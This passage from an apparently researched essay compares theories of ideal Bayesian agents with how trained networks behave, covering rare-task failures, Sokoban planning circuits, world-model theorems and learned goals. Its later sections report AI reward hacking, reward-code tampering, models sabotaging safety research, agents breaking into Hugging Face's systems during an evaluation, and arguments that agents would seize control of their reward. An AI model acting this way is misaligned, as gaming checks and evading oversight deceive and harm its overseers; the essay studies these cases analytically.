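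Li and Teng construct a predictor to show that an error of order η/w can occur. They start with the mixture and choose an opening that one environment always produces but to which the mixture assigns very low probability. They replace the next predictions after that opening with one half and leave the others unchanged.

For example, suppose there are 2^20 equally common environments, and each prints its own 20-bit code followed by endless zeros. The mixture gives each bit of the code a probability of one half and assigns probability one to each zero after that, so its log loss is 20 bits and its error is 10. Now choose one code and make the predictor assign probability one half to each of the 10,485 symbols that follow it. When this code comes up, the log loss rises by 10,485 bits and the error by about 5,242. But it comes up only once in 1,048,576 sequences, so the average log loss rises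 from 20 to 20.01 bits and the average error from 10 to 10.005.

The tolerance η therefore limits the predictor's total error across environments, with the error in each environment multiplied by its prior weight w. A predictor can use all of η on one environment or divide it among many, but it cannot use the full amount on each. With a universal prior, w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment, so each extra bit of program length doubles the error that a given share of η allows.

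A distribution-shift theorem covers the cases between one environment and all of them. Suppose people use the network on a different mix of tasks, in which no environment is more than C times as common as it was in training. The average error then exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new mix by at most

0.69 × ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )².

Suppose a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data and users want only those tasks. Then C is 1,000 and the limit is about 28 (again with η = 0.01). If engineers raise the family's share to 10 per cent and train to the same tolerance, the limit falls to about 3.2. But the limit for the original mix rises from 0.007 to about 0.17, because the other tasks now make up only 90 per cent of the data. Li and Teng give this as a reason to add synthetic data for neglected tasks, and to keep some of the old data when fine-tuning a model on new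 tasks.

They also consider squaring each sequence's log loss before averaging. In the example with the codes, the spoiled predictions barely change the average loss, but they raise the average squared loss from 400 to about 505, which an engineer would notice. However, the predictor that minimizes average squared loss is generally not exactly the Bayesian mixture.

### What the theorem leaves open

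Li and Teng prove that a bad predictor exists within the tolerance, not that training would produce it. In the example, a network that had learned to print zeros after every other code would need a special exception to fail after this one. Failure is more plausible if the rare environment follows a rule useful nowhere else, because learning the rule would barely lower the average loss. A training run of 64 million sequences, the number Grau-Moya and colleagues used, would include such an environment about 60 times.

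Nobody can calculate w for real tasks. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and for a language model trained on human text, nobody has a list of the environments or an agreed way to tell them apart. The value of η is also unknown, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on human text, but it is probably much larger than 0.01 bits per sequence. Suppose a network's loss is 0.01 bits per symbol above the ideal on sequences of 1,000 bits, so that η is 10. The network could then guess at random throughout every environment in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the training data. For a one-in-a-million environment, the theorem's limit on the total error would be about 11.5 million. The error can never exceed 2 per symbol, or 2,000 in total, so this limit would not exclude any possible error.

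Li and Teng extend the average result to networks trained on a finite sample, which adds a term that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. But the rate depends on the probability of the rarest sequence, so in the example with a million codes, their proof guarantees nothing until the training set contains at least eight trillion sequences. They disclose that AI tools drafted all the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

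An exact Bayesian mixture needs only about log₂(1/w) bits of evidence to recognise an environment with prior weight w, or about 20 bits if the weight is one in a million. A clear instruction can supply much more than that. If a network still fails when the prompt makes the task unmistakable, the task's low prior weight cannot fully explain the failure, and the network may have learned the task badly.

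### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Three years before this theorem, in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted how training on next-word prediction would cause language models to fail. They expected models to do worse on tasks that are rare in Internet text and when the correct answer is improbable text. They expected improbable inputs to have a smaller effect. They made these predictions even for tasks where a simple rule determines the only right answer, so probability should not matter.

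Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and this shift is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

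McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffling the words. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became a question about dogs climbing a jungle, and then the same words in a jumbled order. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent on four of the comparisons.

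| Task | What varies | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42 | 23 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input | 21 | 11 |

McCoy and colleagues derive the effect of the answer's probability from Bayes' rule. The best answer is the one that maximises

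P(input | answer) × P(answer).

In a cipher, only one answer could have produced the input, so the first factor should rule out all the others. But a network estimates this factor imperfectly and leaves some probability on wrong answers. Suppose it gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 under the right sentence and 0.001 under a similar wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 10,000 times as common in ordinary text, the odds favour the wrong sentence by about 11 to 1. McCoy and colleagues are describing how language models behave, and do not claim that the models actually compute these two factors. Their claim is only about which cases are harder, since better prompting can raise accuracy on all of them.

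### Tests on later models

Training for reasoning reduces these effects without removing them. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on the cipher rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, scoring 100 per cent on acronyms formed from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent on those formed from the second letters. But it used far more tokens for the second-letter acronyms, and a gap in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical than reverse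 alphabetical order.

A correct chain of thought does not always prevent such errors. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly decoded a four-word cipher as "good deeds bring joy". When given two nonsense words, GPT-4o wrote out the correct steps but decoded "udnler" as "ranker". The correct answer was "rakibo", found by moving each letter back three places. This is a single case, but the error turned a meaningless string into an English word, as we would expect from the Bayesian argument. *CipherBank* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several models, which generally decrypted passages such as Shakespeare quotations better than text resembling private records.

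The most demanding recent tests use obscure programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2 per cent in any of five rare languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and programs in another, Shakespeare, read like the dialogue of a play.

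In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave the problems to coding agents that could edit files and run programs without limit. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with GPT-5.4's best result from five prompting methods in the third column. For comparison, Python has 684,596 public repositories by the same count.

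| Language | Public repositories | GPT-5.4, prompting only | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 |

Python has about 62,000 times as many repositories as the Shakespeare programming language, but 16 bits of evidence would offset that ratio. The prompts provided far more than that, since they named the language and included its full documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. An exact Bayesian mixture that included programmers fluent in Shakespeare would not fail like this, so the low scores without tools are better evidence of poor approximation than of reasonable uncertainty about the task.

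However, these languages are difficult as well as rare, and their difficulty could also explain the low scores. Their designers made them difficult on purpose, and a fluent human programmer would also take longer to write in Brainfuck than in Python. The scores also don't follow the repository counts. GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, although Befunge-98 is much rarer, and the model solved no problems in Whitespace, which is more common than either Befunge-98 or Shakespeare.

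The agents' logs show how the stronger ones got around the problem. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly, and it failed the tests. Opus 4.6 then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The agents did much better when they could work mostly in a language that is common in training data, so a weakness in a rare environment need not limit a system that can translate the problem into a familiar one.

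These experiments also showed the contrast Li and Teng describe between average performance and performance on rare cases. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairs to popular Python projects, six agents scored between 73.0 and 79.6 per cent. On the rare languages, their averages ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 per cent. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified but came last on the rare languages. However, two other mainstream tests separated the agents by 33 and 44 points, so common benchmarks can also reveal the differences.

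### Would ordinary statistics have predicted the same?

Ordinary statistics largely predicted these failures. McCoy and colleagues relied on Bayes' rule and the familiar fact that networks do better with more examples, neither of which requires a universal machine. Li and Teng's theorem doesn't require one either, since it holds for any prior, and they published it after most of these results.

The cipher results count against a prior based on program length. Programs for shifts of 12 and 13 differ only in one small number, so such a prior gives them nearly the same weight on most universal machines. But GPT-4's performance tracked how often each cipher appears in human text. This fits the earlier picture of language models as mixtures over sources of human text.

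Ebtekar and colleagues would reply with their No Free Lunch argument that ordinary statistics cannot explain why a general-purpose model succeeds at all on new kinds of problem. This is a fair objection to ordinary statistics as a complete theory of learning, but it is no reason to credit their own theory with predicting which cipher GPT-4 would find harder.

Li and Teng's distinctive contribution is the scale η/w, but none of these experiments tests it, because none measures η or w. Researchers could test it with artificial data by training networks on environments of equal difficulty, varying only how often each occurs, and calculating the exact mixture for comparison. If the excess error grew more slowly than 1/w as environments became rarer, training would not be producing the worst predictors that the theorem allows.

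Researchers could try to infer an existing language model's prior from its behaviour. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave random strings to small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models and measured the probability they gave to each of the 26 possible cipher shifts. Random strings give no reason to favour any shift, so a consistent preference must come from the model. Each model clearly preferred some shifts, and the preferences differed between models. Cheng and colleagues stress that the inferred prior summarises behaviour and need not correspond to anything stored in the network. It may also differ from the training frequencies that w stands for. But it could still be used to predict failures in advance, for example that a model will be worst at decoding the shifts it gives the least probability.

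### When a predictor acts

A network can fail simply because it approximates the Bayesian mixture imperfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure called self-delusion, which affects even a perfect mixture when people use it to choose actions.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, left or right with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the correct door. A network trains on records of these games, which show the door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It learns to predict each door with probability one half, and to predict a prize with certainty once the expert has chosen a door. Both predictions are correct for games that the expert plays.

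When the network plays the game itself, it samples a door from its own predictions. If it picks the left door, that choice becomes part of the sequence it predicts from. In every training game where the expert chose left, the prize was there, so the network wrongly treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is. It predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

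In symbols, let θ be the hidden location, a the chosen door and o what the player then sees. A predictor that treats its own action as an observation computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the probability that an informed expert would choose a if the location were θ. It is useful evidence when the expert made the choice, but the network chose without knowing θ. The correct calculation leaves this factor out:

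P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

In causal inference, do(a) means that someone set the action a from outside, so it carries no information about its usual causes. Under this formula, the probability that the prize is behind the left door stays at one half until that door opens.

Later observations do not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in their model picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When a predictor treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other machine, by 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so they double after the predictor chooses a machine and loses. If it chooses a machine and wins, they increase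 18-fold.

In two of the three simulated runs without the corrected formula, the predictor settled on a bad machine. In one of these, it chose that machine 19 times in 20 and won only five times. In all three runs with the corrected formula, the predictor tried several machines and eventually chose the best one most of the time. Six runs is a small sample, but the calculation explains why the results differ.

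An ordinary warning about unfamiliar inputs would not cover this failure, because the sequence the network has read after picking the left door appeared in half its training games. More data, a larger network or a lower log loss would not help, because the prediction is already optimal for the training distribution. Textbook causal inference would identify the problem without reference to program length, which is again irrelevant, because the expert's knowledge is a hidden common cause of the choice and the outcome.

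Ortega and colleagues propose to prevent self-delusion by changing how the network is trained to act. During training, the network predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done, and the training program penalises the network according to the probability it gave that action. The network's own action stays in its history, so the network learns how little evidence that action gives about θ. Training on observations still uses ordinary log loss. If training succeeds, the network's predictions approach those of the corrected formula.

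This method needs an expert who can respond to the network's choices, so recorded games are not enough. If the expert opened the left-hand door in a recording and the network chooses the right-hand one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened the right-hand door does not show it either, because the prize was probably in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem that needs further assumptions about the hidden causes.

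Language models face the same difficulty, because most of their training text comes from people who know things that the text does not state. A model may therefore treat a sentence it has just generated as if an informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined restaurant assistant that keeps insisting cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. They expect little harm when the observations reveal the hidden facts clearly enough, which is probably true for a coding agent that receives an error message after each failed program.

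These calculations and simulations do not establish whether today's chat models delude themselves in this way. Reinforcement learning might reduce the problem, since it rewards a model for the results of its own actions, but only if false confidence lowers the reward. A direct test would have a model guess at random about a hidden fact and later ask how confident it is in the guess. In a comparison conversation, the same guess would be labeled as the output of a random number generator. If the model were consistently more confident in the guess it had made itself, that would be evidence of self-delusion. The test would also have to check that the model was not just repeating a recent phrase.

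## Do trained networks contain the planners and goals that theories of agency describe?

AIXI and similar theories describe agents that predict the results of possible actions and choose the ones that best serve a goal. Engineers who train a network by reinforcement learning reward it for good results, but they don't program it to choose actions this way. The network might learn to plan towards a goal, or it might learn a large collection of habits that happen to earn reward. The two kinds of network could behave alike throughout training and differently afterwards.

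Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named the first possibility mesa-optimisation. By their definition, an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess program that examines continuations and scores the resulting positions is an optimiser, but a bottle cap that reliably holds water in is not, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, so if it produces a network that searches, there are two objectives. The base objective is the loss or reward used in training, and the mesa-objective is the one used in the network's own search, which no programmer wrote down.

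Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

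Behaviour alone can't confirm the hypothesis, because an observer can find an objective that fits any system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Confirming the hypothesis would require finding the search and the objective inside the network and showing that they control what it does. Hubinger and colleagues also admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

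### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

The best-studied candidate is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, a kind of LSTM whose internal state is laid out like the board. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and it updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its neighbours. The layers run three times before each move. During training, the network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. It gets no simulator for looking ahead and no search procedure.

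Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when it processed the opening position several times before moving. This suggests planning, but extra computation might also help a network that relies on elaborate habits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a network as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

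The researchers looked for plans by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activations. One probe uses the 32 numbers for a square to predict which way the agent will next push a box off it, or that this will never happen. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

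To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and added an arrow pointing along the long route. When they redirected the agent's path, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When they redirected a box, it took the long route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random changes of the same size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time for the agent and 4 to 32 per cent of the time for boxes.

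In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on difficult standard levels, with a network of the same design. Their box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 82 per cent when they counted it as a success if they could send the box in any of the other three directions without obviously ruining the level. Changing the agent's planned path worked only 7 per cent of the time on average. The network's behaviour therefore seems to be driven by its plans for boxes, with the agent's path mostly following from them.

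They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these detours than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the network wait six steps before acting removed about three quarters of the early circling. The agent probably circles because training rewarded delay when its plan was not ready.

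### How the network builds a plan

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the calculation through the weights. They found that many of the 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) already work like the arrows that the probes had decoded. A high value in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The network builds routes from these values as follows:

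1. Filters that detect boxes and targets switch on a few arrows beside them.
2. Small patterns of weights extend each arrow to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker patterns make the route turn.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same patterns carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route grow.
4. Where routes compete on a square, each direction suppresses the others and the strongest one survives.
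5. Other channels pick out the agent's next move from the finished route.

The researchers tested these steps by interfering with them. Repeatedly erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the network's success rate by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10 per cent. To test the third step, they found cases where a route was fading next to a negative value and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 49 per cent for those that hold short-term plans. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that make directions suppress each other left both routes active. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed the same main structures.

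This is strong evidence that the network internally builds and revises plans. But its method differs from textbook search, in which a program generates complete future positions, estimates the value of each and compares them. The Sokoban network keeps only one map of the board and extends pieces of many routes on it at once. Where two pieces conflict, the network compares them at a single square.

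The network also has no direct measure of route length. It usually finds the shorter of two routes because arrows spread one square at a time, so a short route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The training reward always favours fewer steps, but the network selects whichever route is completed first and most strongly.

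### Is this a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their view of the network. In 2024, they reported, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a representation of a plan's value, and the levels that needed more thinking time did not match those where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions. In 2025, after tracing the mechanism, they presented the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They argue that the strength of a route's activations serves as a learned value, which targets raise and obstacles lower.

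Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". It generates alternatives, rejects some and acts on the one it selects, which is search in a reasonable sense. But nobody has found a separate objective that it uses to score finished plans. Its preference for boxes on targets is built into where routes start and how they spread, so, unlike a chess program's scoring function, it could not be replaced without changing the search. The network is better described as a planner for one kind of problem than as a bundle of reflexes or a small AIXI.

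The mechanism explains some of the network's failures. The 2024 study tested the network on larger boards by replacing its final stage with probes that can read a board of any size. The network solved simple zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed on boards 16 by 16 or larger, however long it ran. The 2025 study found that activations fade as a route gets longer, because training on small boards had made the weights strong enough only for short distances.

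Suppose each new square keeps 85 per cent of the signal. About 20 per cent is then left after a 10-square route, and about 0.15 per cent after a 40-square route. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 means each square passes on 102 per cent, so the signal no longer fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the real weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25. With larger factors, it could get stuck on a wrong route that it could no longer erase. The ordinary account of failure predicts trouble on large boards, but understanding the mechanism also made it possible to explain the trouble and partly fix it. That understanding came from examining the weights, and no theory of ideal agents predicted the fading.

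### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The weights that extend routes encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a model of the game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent of any design must have learned a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can then estimate it from the agent's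 choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a button sometimes turns on a light. We tell the agent to press it 100 times and to use its first action to bet on whether the light will come on at most k times or more than k times. If an optimal agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, the probability that a press turns on the light must be about 0.7. We learn this without looking inside the agent. For goals of up to 101 stages and δ = 0.1, the theorem limits the error in this estimate to about 0.07.

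The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Even where the theorem applies, a very competent agent could be badly wrong about a rare event, such as a disaster. If P is 0.001, the same values of n and δ allow an error of almost 0.005, which is almost five times the probability itself.

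*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act at random. For random agents, δ has to be below one half. An agent that picks between the two bets by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so if δ could be one half or more, an agent that knows nothing about the button would meet the requirement.

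Real systems do not meet these premises exactly. The world changes, nobody can list its states, and no one has shown that an existing AI agent stays within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on every long task. But the conclusion may not need all of the premises. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. Because the environment was small and artificial, this result is weak evidence of how much of the real world one could recover from a language model.

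More importantly for the mechanism claim, the theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, and it would contain the model in the same sense that the two counters that predicted coin flips contained the curve of credences. In the Sokoban studies, researchers altered the representations and observed the effects, which provides a kind of evidence that the theorem cannot.

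### Is a misgeneralised goal more than a habit?

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In the standard example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a small percentage of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

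One can describe such an agent as wanting to reach the end of the level, or as having learned to move right and jump over things. In CoinRun, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Saying that the agent has the goal of reaching the end explains more than the habit does only if the agent would change its methods to get there. One could test this with levels where the route to the end first leads left. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck, while one aiming for the end would go left.

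Mazes come closer to such a test. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right part of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent often still went to the upper right corner. Reaching a corner of a maze usually requires some turns away from it, so "move up and right" is not enough to explain this. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network of this kind and identified eleven channels that track the cheese. They could partly steer the agent by altering these channels. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

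"Goal" is a useful word for such a network, because someone who knows which channels represent the destination can predict where the agent will go after an intervention. But the maze network does not seem to have a single measure of success that applies everywhere, as AIXI does. Whether training tends to favour harmful goals because they are simple or numerous is a separate question, and answering it requires assumptions about how training selects among networks.

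### Do language models have utilities?

Economists represent consistent preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether the choices of language models fit such a function. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, and fitted a model in which outcome A beats outcome B with probability

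Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility between answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1, B's is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose A about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fit improves as language models become more capable, and conclude that these models form increasingly coherent value systems.

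The models' coherent answers are a real regularity in behaviour. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function fits a cycle. But a good predictor of human text would also give coherent answers, since people consistently say that they would rather save ten lives than one. A larger model might be more consistent because it predicts such statements better. Mazeika and colleagues reply that utilities can also be decoded from the models' activations, and that larger models more often choose their highest-utility outcome when answering open-ended questions. Decoding shows that the information is present in the activations, as with other probes. The choices are better evidence, although answering a question is very different from working towards an outcome over many steps.

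Critics also doubt that the questions measure anything stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that language models' answers to surveys about cultural values changed greatly with the format of the questions. Forced choices also require a model with no view to name one of the two outcomes. If its small leanings are consistent, the fitted utilities will show a preference that might disappear if it could answer "neither". A stronger test would fit the utilities in one format and use them to predict what the model does in another, ideally in a task where its choices require giving something up.

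### Will capable agents interfere with their reward?

The theory of ideal agents makes one prediction about failure that researchers can compare with recent events. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards. If people send it a large reward when they are satisfied with the state of the world, the agent could conclude that its goal is to satisfy them, or that its goal is to receive the reward signal itself. Every reward it has received fits both hypotheses. It could tell them apart by interfering with the signal, for example by covering a sensor with a picture of a high score.

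An agent that plans far ahead can find this experiment worthwhile even if it thinks the second hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, and covering the sensor earns 1 if the signal is what counts and 0 otherwise. If the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent, it loses 0.7 on average by covering the sensor for one step. But if the trick works, the agent gains an extra 0.2 on each of the next 1,000 steps. That is a total of 200, or 20 on average given the 10 per cent probability. The trial is worthwhile whenever the probability is above about 0.4 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also argue that such an agent would try to secure its reward against human interference. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that, under two assumptions, the agent would outcompete people for resources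 such as energy.

The argument takes for granted that the agent plans to maximise reward. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, after the network takes action a, the training program changes the weights by

Δw = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action, R is the reward, b is the average reward and α sets the size of the step. Reward makes the actions that preceded it more or less likely. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone to want it. In Turner's view, training shapes whatever computations led to the reward, and those may be about doors, coins or boxes.

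The two accounts differ most clearly over actions the agent has never tried. If a network would cover its sensor in only one episode in a billion, a million training episodes will almost certainly include no example, so training can't reinforce the trick. An AIXI-like agent would work out the benefit in advance and cover the sensor. The Sokoban network fits Turner's account better, since it chooses between routes without regard to a cost that was part of every reward. But it has no information about the world outside its puzzle. A language model was trained on text about tests, scoring programs and cheating, so it may come up with a trick without first trying it by chance during training.

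Language models sometimes cheat on their tests, a behaviour called reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead took the correct answer from the scoring program as it ran. On a broader set of tasks, where it usually could not see how the scoring worked, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs. Reward hacking fits both accounts, because a planner that wanted reward would do it, and so would a network whose training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

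If a model interfered with its reward process without having practised doing so, that would be stronger evidence that it seeks to maximise reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that offered easier ways to cheat, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Cheating can therefore spread to reward tampering, as Cohen and colleagues feared, but a model determined to maximise reward would probably have tampered more often than about once in 700 trials.

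Later work at Anthropic supports Turner's emphasis on what training reinforces. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging research on AI safety. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model earned reward in the same way in both cases, so a goal of maximising reward does not by itself explain the difference.

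In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. This motive is closer than ordinary cheating to what Cohen and colleagues predicted, because an agent that is unsure what determines its reward has a reason to investigate. But training that had often rewarded attention to scoring programs could produce the same interest in an agent with no general desire for reward. The finding also rests on what the agents did and wrote, which is evidence about their behavioural objective. To identify a mesa-objective, researchers would have to find what represents the score inside the network, alter it, and see whether the agents still looked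 for the scorer.

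## Do arguments from simplicity to hidden or hostile goals carry over to trained networks?

Several well-known arguments use a measure of simplicity to predict that a system is likely to have hidden or hostile goals, without examining the system. According to the most extreme one, even Solomonoff induction poses a danger, although it only makes predictions and has no goals.

### Worlds inside short programs

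Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is malign, and Mark Xu explained the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose people use Solomonoff induction to predict a camera's output and will base an important decision on the predictions. Some programs that fit this output may simulate intelligent beings who want to influence that decision. The table lists the steps of the argument and the computation each one needs.

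| Step | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| A short program simulates a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve there. | The predictor must run the program for as long as evolution takes. |
| The beings work out their physics and realise that someone may be reading part of their universe as a prediction. | Little more than the simulation already uses. |
| They work out where people use the universal prior for important decisions, and what those people observe. | They must simulate other universes inside their own. |
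| They write correct predictions in the places a simple program would read, so their program keeps its weight. | They need to keep the second simulation running. |
| At the decisive moment, they write a false prediction that serves their own aims. | Almost none. |

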